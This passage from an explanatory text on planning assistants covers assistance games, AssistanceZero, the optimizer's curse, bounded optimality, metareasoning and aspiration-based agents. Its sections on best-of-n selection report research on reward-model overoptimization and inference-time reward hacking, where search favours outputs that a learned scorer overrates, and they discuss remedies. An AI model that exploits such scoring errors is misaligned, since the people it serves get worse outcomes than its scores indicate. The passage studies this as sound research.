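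A person who knows that the assistant is watching may also adapt to it, as in the paperclip example. Finding the best pair of policies for two agents who each have private information is NEXP-complete. (NEXP is like NP, but with exponential time for checking a solution.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier because only $\theta$ is private. These games reduce to a POMDP, but each action in it has to specify what the person would do under every possible $\theta$. With five possible sets of preferences and ten actions for each agent, there are $10^5 \times 10$, or a million, joint actions at every step, according to a formula in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The paper's modified Bellman equation avoids this growth by using the fact that the person knows $\theta$.

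Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a game without any planning ahead. In each of many rounds, the person learns that round's preference and acts, and the assistant responds. With ten preferences and ten actions each, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies. The researchers found polynomial-time methods by which the two can learn to cooperate, with an average score that approaches at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. This works because the problem has diminishing returns, like the choices for which Camara's greedy method guarantees one half. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which specialists consider very unlikely. (RP contains the problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of missing a "yes".)

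### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant can cope with hidden preferences on a large scale. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, and this one has more than $10^{400}$. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint, and the assistant helps without seeing it. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Placing or breaking a block earns a point if it brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses a point if it takes the building further from it.

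The researchers first tried PPO, a common trial-and-error method that makes actions more likely if high scores followed them. PPO easily learned to build known houses, but the assistants it trained hardly helped with unknown ones. Early in training, most guesses were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The scores were also noisy because they depended partly on the person's actions.

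AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero with a neural network that takes the history of the game as input and predicts the goal and the person's next action, in addition to outputting a policy and a value as AlphaZero does. During Monte Carlo tree search, the program picks an action for the assistant, samples the person's reaction from the predicted actions, and calculates the points by averaging over the predicted goals.

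An exact belief would contain a probability for each of the $10^{400}$ houses. The network returns only the probability of each block type at each location, which takes 11,000 numbers. It computes these directly from the history, so the program never has to apply Bayes' rule to whole houses. The planner needs only these single-location probabilities because the score is a sum over blocks. If the person cared about symmetry, for example, separate probabilities for the left and right walls would not be enough.

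Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games on houses that were not in the training data. The "person" was a network trained to imitate people:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
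| AssistanceZero without search during use | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. Removing the search during testing did not lower its performance. The program had run 100 simulations per action during training, and the network had apparently learned from the results. In the tests, it ran only 20 simulations, about as many as an older graphics card could run in real time, so the result doesn't show that a much longer search wouldn't help. In chess, much longer searches helped a great deal.

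The network's memory mattered more. In a smaller test, AssistanceZero built 25% of the house, while a version without memory made no net contribution. This would make sense if the main difficulty is inferring a hidden goal from a series of actions.

The assistant also depends on its model of the person. The researchers compared eight such models, using 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses. Two models that only tried to maximize the score predicted people's actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The best models combined imitation with tree search. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a simulated person was still learning which options were good, and an assistant that assumed the person's choices were already nearly optimal could lead to worse results than having no assistant.

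In one study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper, in varied order. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also noticed that it learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the others itself.

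These results show that the worst-case theorems don't rule out useful help when the number of possible goals is enormous. But they come from a single task, and the designers knew in advance that every goal was a grid of blocks and that every block counted equally. The participants copied a blueprint, so none of them had to work out what they wanted. An assistant that plans someone's day can't assume any of this, and it would also need a realistic model of how the person reacts to its suggestions.

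### The optimizer's curse

An assistance game assumes that the person's true preferences are among the candidates. If they aren't, more evidence may not help. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) finds that a robot whose preference model omits something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely. It also shows that, under general conditions, optimizing a fixed and incomplete list of preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. The conditions include shared resources. For example, if the preference model scores work, exercise and errands but not phone calls to family, all four still compete for the same 12 hours, so a planner that improves the score will squeeze out the calls.

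Random errors also cause trouble, even if they are too low as often as too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. This gap is smaller if the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulated figures behind this last point, but it still holds.

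Suppose that the true worth of the assistant's plans varies normally around zero with a spread of one unit, and that the score adds an independent error with the same spread. Scores then have a spread of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 spreads above the mean, so the winning plan scores 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6 units. Its expected true worth is

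$$\mathbb{E}[\text{worth} \mid \text{score}] = \frac{\sigma_{\text{worth}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{worth}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2} \times \text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4.6 = 2.3.$$

Half of the highest-scoring plan's apparent advantage is luck. The plan is still much better than average, so searching is still useful, but further search improves the plan's true worth only about half as much as its score. Scoring 1,000 plans takes one second, while scoring $10^{12}$ takes 32 years. The longer search would raise the winning plan's true worth from 2.3 to about 5.0 and its score from 4.6 to about 10.1.

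The formula also shows how to correct the scores, by shrinking each one towards the average. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar 2007 paper co-written by the blogger both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis to estimate from the data how far to shrink the scores. If all the errors have the same spread, shrinking makes the predictions more accurate but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a score of 4 with an error spread of 2 shrinks to 0.8, while a score of 2 with an error spread of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the plan with the lower original score is the better choice.

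### What heavy-tailed errors change

Very large errors are rare, but they are far more common under a heavy-tailed distribution than under a normal one. A preference model may make such errors on kinds of days missing from its training data, where nothing keeps its scores reasonable.

Suppose the model is exactly right about almost every plan, but gives one in 10,000 an undeserved bonus of between 100 and 1,000 points. If the search comes across any such plan, that plan wins, and because the bonuses dwarf all real differences, its true worth is on average about zero. The table compares this case with the normal errors from before:

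| Plans scored | Time | True worth of the winner, normal errors | True worth of the winner, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 seconds | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 10 seconds | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3.1 | 0.0 |

When the preference model makes rare but large errors, the person gets the best result if the assistant searches for about one second. After 100 seconds, the assistant has almost certainly found a plan that the model greatly overrates, and the person gets a day no better than one picked at random. The model scores 99.99% of plans correctly, so the problem can't be detected from its average accuracy.

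The outcome depends on whether errors or real differences produce the most extreme scores. If a few days really are wonderful and the errors are small, the highest scores mostly belong to those days, and searching longer keeps finding better ones. The table also assumes that errors are independent. In practice, similar plans probably have similar errors, so a search that tries small variations on an ordinary day may never reach a plan with a large error, but one that follows rising scores from plan to plan may quickly find such plans.

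### Best-of-*n* selection

This effect is easiest to observe in best-of-*n* selection, in which a system generates $n$ candidates, scores each with a preference model and returns the highest-scoring one. The assistant that writes twenty drafts of a message and picks one works this way. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls best-of-*n* perhaps the most widely used way to improve a language model's answers at the time of use.

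The classic measurements come from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so a large preference model played the part of the person. The researchers trained smaller preference models on its judgments and then selected answers with the smaller ones. As $n$ grew, the score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose, levelled off and could then fall. For best-of-*n* selection, they described the large model's score by

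$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the system would normally produce, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, for example, the best number of candidates is about 150, and picking from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. The decline is slow because $d$ grows very slowly with $n$, and it was weaker with larger preference models and more training data. These experiments used a model in place of a person, so they measured disagreement between two models, not between a model and people.

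More recent work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a rise and fall as characteristic of ordinary best-of-*n* selection on reasoning tasks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that such selection suffers from this problem when $n$ is large, and a result that training a language model on human feedback can exploit the preference model's errors if they are heavy-tailed. In *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's controller proposes several actions and a learned scorer picks one. As the number of proposals grew, the scorer increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high.

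Tree searches are exposed to the same errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* notes that most methods of this kind for language models, including Monte Carlo tree search, assume that the score they maximize is exactly right. That is true in chess but may not be for written reasoning, even for single steps. *Whether or Where?* (2026) mentions tests in which fluent steps still scored highly after researchers corrupted their content. A search that scores many steps has many chances to pick a fluent but wrong one.

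The more plans a planner compares, the more strongly it selects for errors in the preference model, however fast the algorithm or computer. Dynamic programming finds the highest-scoring of $10^{12}$ plans in two minutes, but it exposes the person to as many scoring errors as 32 years of exhaustive search would. When the preference model is flawed, an assistant may therefore serve the person better by comparing only a thousand plausible plans for the day than by finding the highest-scoring plan of all.

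### What the remedies cost

The remedy that adds the least computation, practically none, is to choose at random while favoring candidates with higher scores. This is called soft best-of-*n* selection, and it typically draws each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the scores count. With $\beta = 1$, three days that score 8, 7 and 6 have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. One overestimated score then no longer determines the choice unless it is very large. A candidate with a bonus of 100 points would still be drawn practically every time, unless $\beta$ were so small that the other scores hardly counted. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested the method with 75 candidates and found that no single $\beta$ was best for both safety and success at the task under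 every type of error. The paper calls the benefit modest.

A planner can also penalize uncertainty by scoring every plan with several preference models and subtracting points if they disagree. With five models, scoring takes up to five times as much computation, so a search through 1,000 plans takes up to five seconds instead of one. The increase can be far larger for dynamic programming. If a plan's score is the lowest of its five daily totals, for example, it isn't a sum over hours, so the planner would have to keep track of all five totals, as it did with five conflicting criteria. Subtracting points for disagreement at each hour keeps the score a sum, but it is harsher than necessary, because disagreements at different hours may cancel out. *Whether or Where?* reports that using several preference models can mitigate some cases of overoptimization. But models trained on the same comparisons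 may share the same errors, and penalizing disagreement wouldn't catch those.

The planner can also stay near familiar plans by subtracting points from days that would be improbable under a policy learned from the person's past. If the penalty uses the logarithm of a day's probability, it is a sum over the day's decisions, so dynamic programming still works and needs only one extra evaluation of the policy per state. But the penalty also applies to good new ideas. If the person has never gone to the cinema, the assistant will hardly ever suggest it. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes existing methods of this kind as too conservative because they reject better answers that are only slightly unusual. Its own method also applies a pessimistic penalty, but in the paper's experiments the results kept improving as the number of candidates grew. If this holds more widely, more search could again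 improve plans, but only to the extent that the penalty covers the cases in which the scores are wrong.

The right amount of pessimism depends on the errors in the learned preferences. *Whether or Where?* describes Best-of-Tails, a method that uses the highest scores to estimate how heavy their tail is, then uses that estimate to decide how cautiously to select. This takes little computation once the scores exist. But a heavy tail may come from errors or from a few excellent plans, and the method can't tell which from the scores alone.

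An assistant that is unsure what a person wants can ask them. Suppose dinner with friends is worth 6 points if the person wants a lively day and 2 if they want a quiet one, while an evening at home is worth 3 points if they want a lively day and 6 if they want a quiet one. If there is a 60% chance that they want a lively day, dinner has an expected value of 4.4 points and staying at home 4.2. If the assistant asks first and gets a truthful answer, it can expect 6 points, so the question is worth 1.6 points minus the bother of answering it. To calculate this for a whole day, the assistant has to plan once for each possible answer. With 20 possible questions, two answers to each and two minutes per plan, choosing the best question takes 80 minutes.

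*Estimating Value of Assistance for Online POMDP Robotic Agents* (Goshen and Keren, 2025) studies how a helper can decide whether helping a robot is worthwhile. Computing the exact benefit was too slow for real-time decisions, so Goshen and Keren developed heuristics. One was fast and accurate enough in a standard test problem and a task in which robots handle objects together. The robots lacked information about the world, not about anyone's preferences, but an assistant could estimate the value of its questions about preferences in a similar way.

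Nayebi's results on communication suggest that the assistant can't ask about everything, so it has to choose its questions, and it will choose badly where it is confident and wrong. Hadfield-Menell shows that uncertainty about a person's preferences gives a system a reason to seek supervision. But if the preference model gives a bad day a very high score, and every alternative model under consideration does too, the calculated value of asking is zero.

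The assistant can guard against this by showing the person its best plans whether or not it is uncertain about them. In the example with rare large errors, a search through 10,000 plans finds one undeserved bonus on average, so the five highest-scoring plans almost always include the one that is truly best. If the person can recognize it, four comparisons at 20 seconds each raise the expected worth from 1.4 to about 3.8. After a search through 100,000 plans, about ten plans with undeserved bonuses are at the top of the list, and the first five are usually all average. The longer search takes the computer only 90 seconds more, but the person has to look through about ten times as many bad plans.

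## Rational choice with limited computation

When a preference model makes large errors, further search can do harm. Even when every score is correct, search delays action. Two minutes of planning while the person stands at the door is justified only if it improves the day by more than those two minutes are worth. The rule "always choose the best plan" ignores this delay, so economists and computer scientists have looked for standards of rational choice that a real machine could meet.

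### Three standards of rationality

Perfect rationality, the classical standard in economics and philosophy, requires an agent to act at every moment in the way that maximizes its expected utility, given what it has observed. This leaves no time for calculation. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it loses on time.

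The economist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing instead. The agent examines options one after another and stops at the first that meets a preset score, its aspiration level. If one in 1,000 possible days is good enough, an assistant that scores random days finds one after 1,000 attempts on average, which takes one second. Planning in half-hour steps would need no more attempts, as long as one plan in 1,000 was still good enough. But if the aspiration level is too high, the assistant may search for 32 years and find nothing, and if it is too low, the assistant accepts a poor day when a few more milliseconds would have found a much better one.

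Bounded optimality asks for the best program instead of the best action. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment. Let $V$ be the expected utility of everything that happens, including the effects of delay. Russell and Subramanian define the perfectly rational agent and the bounded-optimal program by

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

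Here $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent may face, with their probabilities. The first formula ranges over every function $f$ from observations to actions, including functions that no computer could evaluate in time. The second ranges only over $\mathcal{L}_M$, the programs that machine $M$ can run, so some program always meets the standard.

Suppose the person needs a plan before a taxi comes, and the taxi is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The assistant has a quick method that takes two seconds and gives a plan worth 2 points, a medium one that takes five seconds and gives one worth 5, and a thorough one that takes seven seconds and gives one worth 7. When the taxi arrives, the person uses the best finished plan, or gets zero points if there is none. The numbers are ten times those in an example by Russell and Subramanian.

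| Agent | What it does | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Gives the best plan immediately | At least 7 |
| Satisficer with a level of 2 | Runs the quick method and stops | 1.6 |
| Satisficer with a level of 5 | Runs the quick method, then the medium one | 2.5 |
| Always thorough | Runs only the thorough method | 2.1 |
| Bounded-optimal | Runs only the medium method | 2.5 |

No program on this computer can achieve what perfect rationality requires, and no sequence of the three methods averages more than 2.5 points. A satisficer reaches 2.5 only if someone chooses its level well. The bounded-optimal program also depends on the machine. On a computer twice as fast, the medium method averages 3.75 points and the thorough one 4.55, so the assistant should switch to the thorough method.

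Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct bounded-optimal programs from a given list of methods. With a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality method that finishes in time. With a fixed loss of value per second, it runs the method whose quality minus the value lost during its running time is highest. With a random deadline, a sequence of methods can be better than any single one, and dynamic programming finds the best sequence. They tested this on a simulated mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At the letter rate that suited both designs best, a sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

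### Optimal up to a constant speed-up

Finding the exactly best program is usually too difficult, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. It resembles the way computer scientists compare algorithms by how their running time grows, ignoring constant factors. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal in the worst case if

$$\exists k, n_0\;\; \forall l', n: \quad n > n_0 \;\Rightarrow\; V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}).$$

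$V^*$ is a program's lowest value in any environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is machine $M$ made $k$ times faster. For some fixed $k$, program $l$ running on $kM$ must do at least as well in its worst case as any other program $l'$ running on $M$, in all sufficiently complex environments. An average-case version compares expected values instead. Both definitions allow any constant $k$, so a program that needs a computer a billion times faster could still qualify.

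Under the weaker standard, one program can handle many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best method for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on. If $t$ seconds are available, the first deadline in this series that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, and all the runs through that one take less than $4t$ in total. A computer four times as fast therefore finishes them in time. In the taxi example, this program would average about 5.5 points on the faster computer, compared with 5.8 for the best possible program.

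If there is no deadline but every second of computation carries a penalty, the program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian have it stop once its solution reaches an aspiration level calculated for that penalty, which makes satisficing part of an asymptotically bounded-optimal design.

### The value of a computation

An agent can also decide for itself what to compute. Rational metareasoning treats each computation as an action. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the time and other resources it uses. The agent keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value.

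Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth 5 or 13 with equal probability. B is worth 9 on average, so an agent that knows only this picks A. If the agent learns B's worth first, it picks B half the time and gets 13, and otherwise picks A and gets 10, for an average of 11.5. Learning B's worth improves the decision by 1.5, so it is worthwhile if the effort of learning it reduces the agent's payoff by less than 1.5. If B could only be worth 5 or 9, the agent would pick A in either case, so learning B's worth would not improve the decision.

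The same reasoning can set an aspiration level. Suppose a random day is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points, and scoring another day uses computation worth half a point. If the best day so far is worth $a$, scoring one more improves it by $(100-a)^2/200$ on average. This is more than half a point as long as $a$ is below 90, so the assistant should stop at the first day worth 90 or more, which it will find after scoring ten days on average.

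In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) model the choice of computations as a Markov decision process. A state is the list of results so far. At each step, the agent either runs a computation at cost $c$ or stops and receives the expected value of the option that looks best. They prove that an optimal agent performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by $c$. In the first example, if each simulation of B costs 0.1, the limit is 1.5 / 0.1 = 15 simulations on average.

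A particular decision can take more computation than average. In one example, an agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with another whose success rate is unknown but is either one third or two thirds. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the agent should keep simulating the second option as long as its successes and failures nearly balance. They may stay balanced for a long time, and the agent can use more computation than the decision was worth. Each further simulation is still rational, because stopping would not recover the computation already used.

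### Looking only one computation ahead

Solving this decision process exactly usually takes too much computation, so planners often calculate the value of a single computation as if they had to act immediately afterwards. This assumption can make them stop searching too early.

Suppose A is again worth 10, while B consists of a meeting and a lunch, each worth 1 or 6 with equal probability. Simulating either one lowers the agent's net payoff by 0.1. B's expected worth is 7, and it rises only to 9.5 if one simulation shows that the meeting or the lunch is worth 6, so the agent would still pick A. Since no single simulation can change the decision, a planner that looks only one computation ahead stops without simulating either.

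But there is a 25% chance that both parts are good and B is worth 12. An agent can simulate the meeting first, then simulate the lunch only if the meeting is good. This improves the decision by 0.5 on average. Subtracting an average of 0.15 for the computation leaves a net gain of 0.35.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can stop too early but never continues when an optimal agent would stop, though the optimal agent might choose a different computation. Stopping is correct if the rule would also stop after every possible series of further results. This is true for the aspiration level of 90, because the best day found so far can't get worse.

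Their remedy, the blinkered policy, considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option, so it would find the gain of 0.35 from simulating both parts of B. If computations about one option reveal nothing about the others, the computation this policy needs grows only in proportion to the number of options. In simulated decisions between 25 options, the blinkered policy clearly outperformed the one-step rule, and it also outperformed UCB1, a standard formula for dividing trials among options.

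UCT, a common form of Monte Carlo tree search, applies UCB1 at every state in the tree. Hay and colleagues argue that UCB1 was designed for a different problem, in which every trial has real consequences and trying a bad option reduces the total reward. Simulating a bad option takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT simulates options with low estimates less often than it should.

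To test this, they modified a Go program called Pachi. At the top of the tree, the modified version chose simulations by an upper limit on their value, stopped when this limit was low, and saved the remaining simulations for later moves. Deeper in the tree, it still used UCT, because simulations there estimate a position's value rather than choose a move. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version. This figure comes from the experiment that calibrated the stopping threshold, so it may slightly overstate the advantage.

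Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Monte Carlo tree search), also account for what the agent may compute after its next action. In their example, a person chooses between a room with two boxes and a room with five, and may then open one box and keep the money. If the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 euros, a blind pick is worth 50 on average in either room. If the person can look inside all the boxes before choosing one, the two-box room is worth 67 on average and the five-box room 83.

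The static value of an action assumes no further computation, as in the blind pick. The dynamic value assumes that the agent will resolve all its uncertainty before it makes later choices. If the agent can do only a limited number of further computations, the true value lies between the two. A planner that selects simulations by dynamic values can therefore take later computations into account without planning each of them. For the assistant, a morning in town that leaves five uncertain evenings open may be worth more than it would seem from the average value of any one evening.

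### Search as allocation of computation

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026), a July preprint, describes many kinds of search as the same decision problem. An algorithm uses computation, observes the results, and returns a decision. The intermediate steps matter only for how much computation they use and how they affect that decision. The algorithm may have a fixed budget, incur a penalty for each computation, or have to continue until it can prove that its answer is the best.

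Tree search and A* both fit this description, but a planner chooses among different kinds of computation in each. In tree search, it can repeat a simulation to get a better average. In A*, it normally examines a state only once, which reveals new states to examine. Tuisov doesn't claim that one rule for choosing computations is best for both.

Tuisov proves that the computation that provides the most information can be an arbitrarily poor choice. Suppose two cafés are equally likely to be the better one, and there is a 10% chance that the client has cancelled. Choosing the wrong café loses 0.02 points, and being wrong about the client loses 10 points. Checking the cafés gives one bit of information, while checking on the client gives 0.47 bits. But the café check improves the decision by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 points, and the client check improves it by 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. An assistant that maximizes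 information therefore checks the cafés and gets 1% of the benefit of checking on the client. This share approaches zero as the difference between the cafés gets smaller.

Information and decision value coincide for one special task. If the final output is a probability forecast and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, the expected improvement from a computation equals the information gained. For other tasks, Tuisov proves an upper limit. If the loss depends only on the unknown quantity and the decision, and is never more than $L_{\max}$, then a computation that provides $I$ units of information about that quantity improves an immediate decision by at most

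$$L_{\max}\sqrt{I/2}.$$

The units are nats, each about 1.44 bits. With losses of up to 10 points, a computation that provides 0.02 nats can improve the decision by at most one point. A computation that provides little information therefore can't improve the decision much, but a computation can also provide a lot of information without improving the decision much.

Tuisov also derives weighted A*, which examines the state with the lowest $g + wh$, where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ the estimated remaining cost. Suppose the search has already found a solution of cost $U$, and examining state $n$ would reveal $X_n$, the cost of the best solution through it. The expected improvement is

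$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U - X_n,\, 0)\big].$$

Now assume that $X_n = g(n) + w\,h(n) + \varepsilon_n$, where the error $\varepsilon_n$ has the same distribution for every state. The expected improvement then never increases as $g + wh$ rises, so a state with the lowest $g + wh$ is the best one to examine. The weight $w$ corrects for an estimate $h$ that is systematically too low. Suppose one route has taken 10 minutes so far with an estimated 20 to go, and another has taken 25 with 8 to go. If the estimates are accurate, the totals are 30 and 33, and the planner should examine the first route. If traffic usually doubles the remaining time, the totals are 50 and 41, and it should examine the second.

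The derivation assumes that all computations require the same resources. It also assumes that examining a state reveals the best solution through it, whereas a real search finds only the next few states. The derivation doesn't prove that the final solution is optimal, and Tuisov leaves open how to estimate the required probabilities in practice. The result explains when weighted A* is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't provide a faster planner.

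### Learning how long to plan

In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained agents for five games in which time passes while the agent plans. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game continues during planning. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays the same, but each simulation uses some of the player's clock time.

Each agent has three parts. A planner like AlphaZero searches for a good action. In the three moving games, a fast policy (the planner's own network without search) acts during the search. A small separate network, the gating policy, sets how long the search lasts. Its inputs are the state of the game, some of the planner's internal features and the planner's estimate of the state's value. The researchers first trained the planner, then kept it fixed and trained the gating policy by trial and error on the game's ordinary score. They didn't need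 a separate penalty for computation, because searching too long lowers the score.

In the moving games, the gating policy chooses to search for one to four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. If it chooses four, the fast policy controls the game for three frames and the planned action follows on the fourth. The search also simulates those three fast actions, so it plans for the situation in which the planned action will be taken.

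| Game | Best fixed search length | Learned search length |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (points) | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris (points) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake (points) | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex (expected score) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (expected score) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The results are averages over at least 100 games. In the moving games, every search length uses an average of 32 simulations per frame, so the gains come from using computation at better times rather than using more of it. The agent reacted quickly on nearly empty Tetris boards and when a ghost was near in Pac-Man, and it searched longer on crowded Tetris boards. In Speed Hex, the learned policy also beat the best hand-designed rule for varying the search length, which scored 0.46.

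Muppidi and colleagues then ran the moving games on one graphics processor and the planner on another, without retraining. At nine frames per second, the scores stayed close to those in simulation. This supports their model of delay, but the planner had a perfect simulator of the game. They also picked the possible search lengths by hand, and the results depended considerably on which version of the planner they used.

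### The regress objection

Metareasoning seems to need the computation it is supposed to save. Suppose the assistant can run ten simulations, and each can test any of the ten options at any of the 12 hours. There are $120^{10}$, or about $6 \times 10^{20}$, sequences of simulations, far more than the $10^{12}$ possible days. To choose the best sequence, the assistant would have to plan which simulations to run, and then decide how much computation to spend on that planning. Russell and Subramanian agree that choosing computations is often harder than the original problem, and Tuisov writes that solving the exact equations is generally as hard as the original search.

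Russell and Subramanian end the regress by moving the optimization from the agent to its designer, who does it once to benefit all the agent's later decisions. A bounded-optimal program only has to do well when it runs. It doesn't have to choose its own computations optimally or prove that it is the best program.

This answers the logical problem, but the designer's task can still be enormous. The number of different programs that fit in eight megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian could construct optimal programs because they considered only sequences of methods from a given list, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve among more general programs. Doing this work only once also assumes that the environment stays the same. If the person's habits change, the designer may have to repeat it. The best program for a hard problem may still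 plan badly, since the definition only guarantees that no other program on that machine does better.

Another reply is that good approximations are enough. The Go experiment supports this, since rough estimates of a simulation's value improved a strong program without giving it more simulations. The one-step rule is also guaranteed never to continue computing when an optimal agent would stop. But it can miss any amount of value that only several computations together would reveal. Each approximation therefore has to be tested on the problem at hand, and success in Go is weak evidence that an approximation will work for planning a person's day.

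A learned budget avoids the regress in practice, because evaluating the gating policy once takes orders of magnitude less time than the search, and no further program decides whether to run it. Muppidi and colleagues showed that this can work in five quite different games, but not how close the learned policy came to the best possible one. The policy also only had to choose among four search lengths. The tree search handled the much larger problem of choosing which plans to examine.

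The objection therefore succeeds against an agent that is supposed to choose every computation optimally while it is deciding, but it is much weaker against a designer who wants an agent to use its computation better than a fixed rule would.

### Aspirations instead of maximization

Some researchers want agents to aim for a target instead of maximizing a score, mainly because they expect powerful maximizers to behave in extreme and unintended ways. SatisfIA, a research project on these "aspiration-based" agents, distinguishes them from satisficers. A satisficer that wants at least 90 points may still choose the plan with the most points. An aspiration-based agent tries to make the expected total equal a target or fall within a target range, so a total that is too high also misses the target.

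The agent works backwards from the end of the task, calculating the highest and lowest expected total from each state to find out which targets are possible. At each step, it chooses actions with probabilities that keep the expected total on target. In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent at a market can buy one or two packs of three apples. If its target is five apples, it can buy two packs with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. It will then bring home five apples on average, although each trip yields either three or six.

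A policy can also meet its target on average and still be dangerous. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent asked to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature, which could randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Its algorithm is therefore designed to mix less extreme actions, and the designer can add safety criteria for choosing among them. These criteria can be applied to more policies than under maximization, because many policies usually meet the same target, while typically only one or a few maximize a score.

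*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several criteria. With two criteria, such as enjoyment and health, the possible pairs of expected totals form a polygon that may have very many corners. The algorithm replaces this polygon with a triangle inside it, whose corners are the expected totals of three known policies. With $d$ criteria, it needs $d+1$ policies. After each step, the algorithm shifts the target range and shrinks it if necessary, so the rest of the plan can still meet it.

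Dima and colleagues prove that the method meets the target in expectation if the world model is correct and the target overlaps the triangle. The computation grows linearly with the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state, and polynomially with the number of criteria. This is an advantage over methods that have to compare a large share of all policies, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

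But the method is tractable only in the sense that dynamic programming is, because it works through a list of all the states, which may be very long. Setting a target doesn't avoid Bylander's theorem either. If an agent gets one point for reaching its goals and zero otherwise, it can meet a target of one point only if some plan is certain to reach them, so deciding whether the target can be met means solving the planning problem.

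Giving up maximization doesn't save computation by itself either. To find the range of possible totals for a single criterion, the assistant has to calculate the maximum, even though it doesn't intend to pursue it, and this takes the same two minutes as finding the best day. Simon's satisficer can stop after one second if one day in 1,000 is good enough, because it needs only an acceptable plan and doesn't have to know the value of the best one.

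## How people plan

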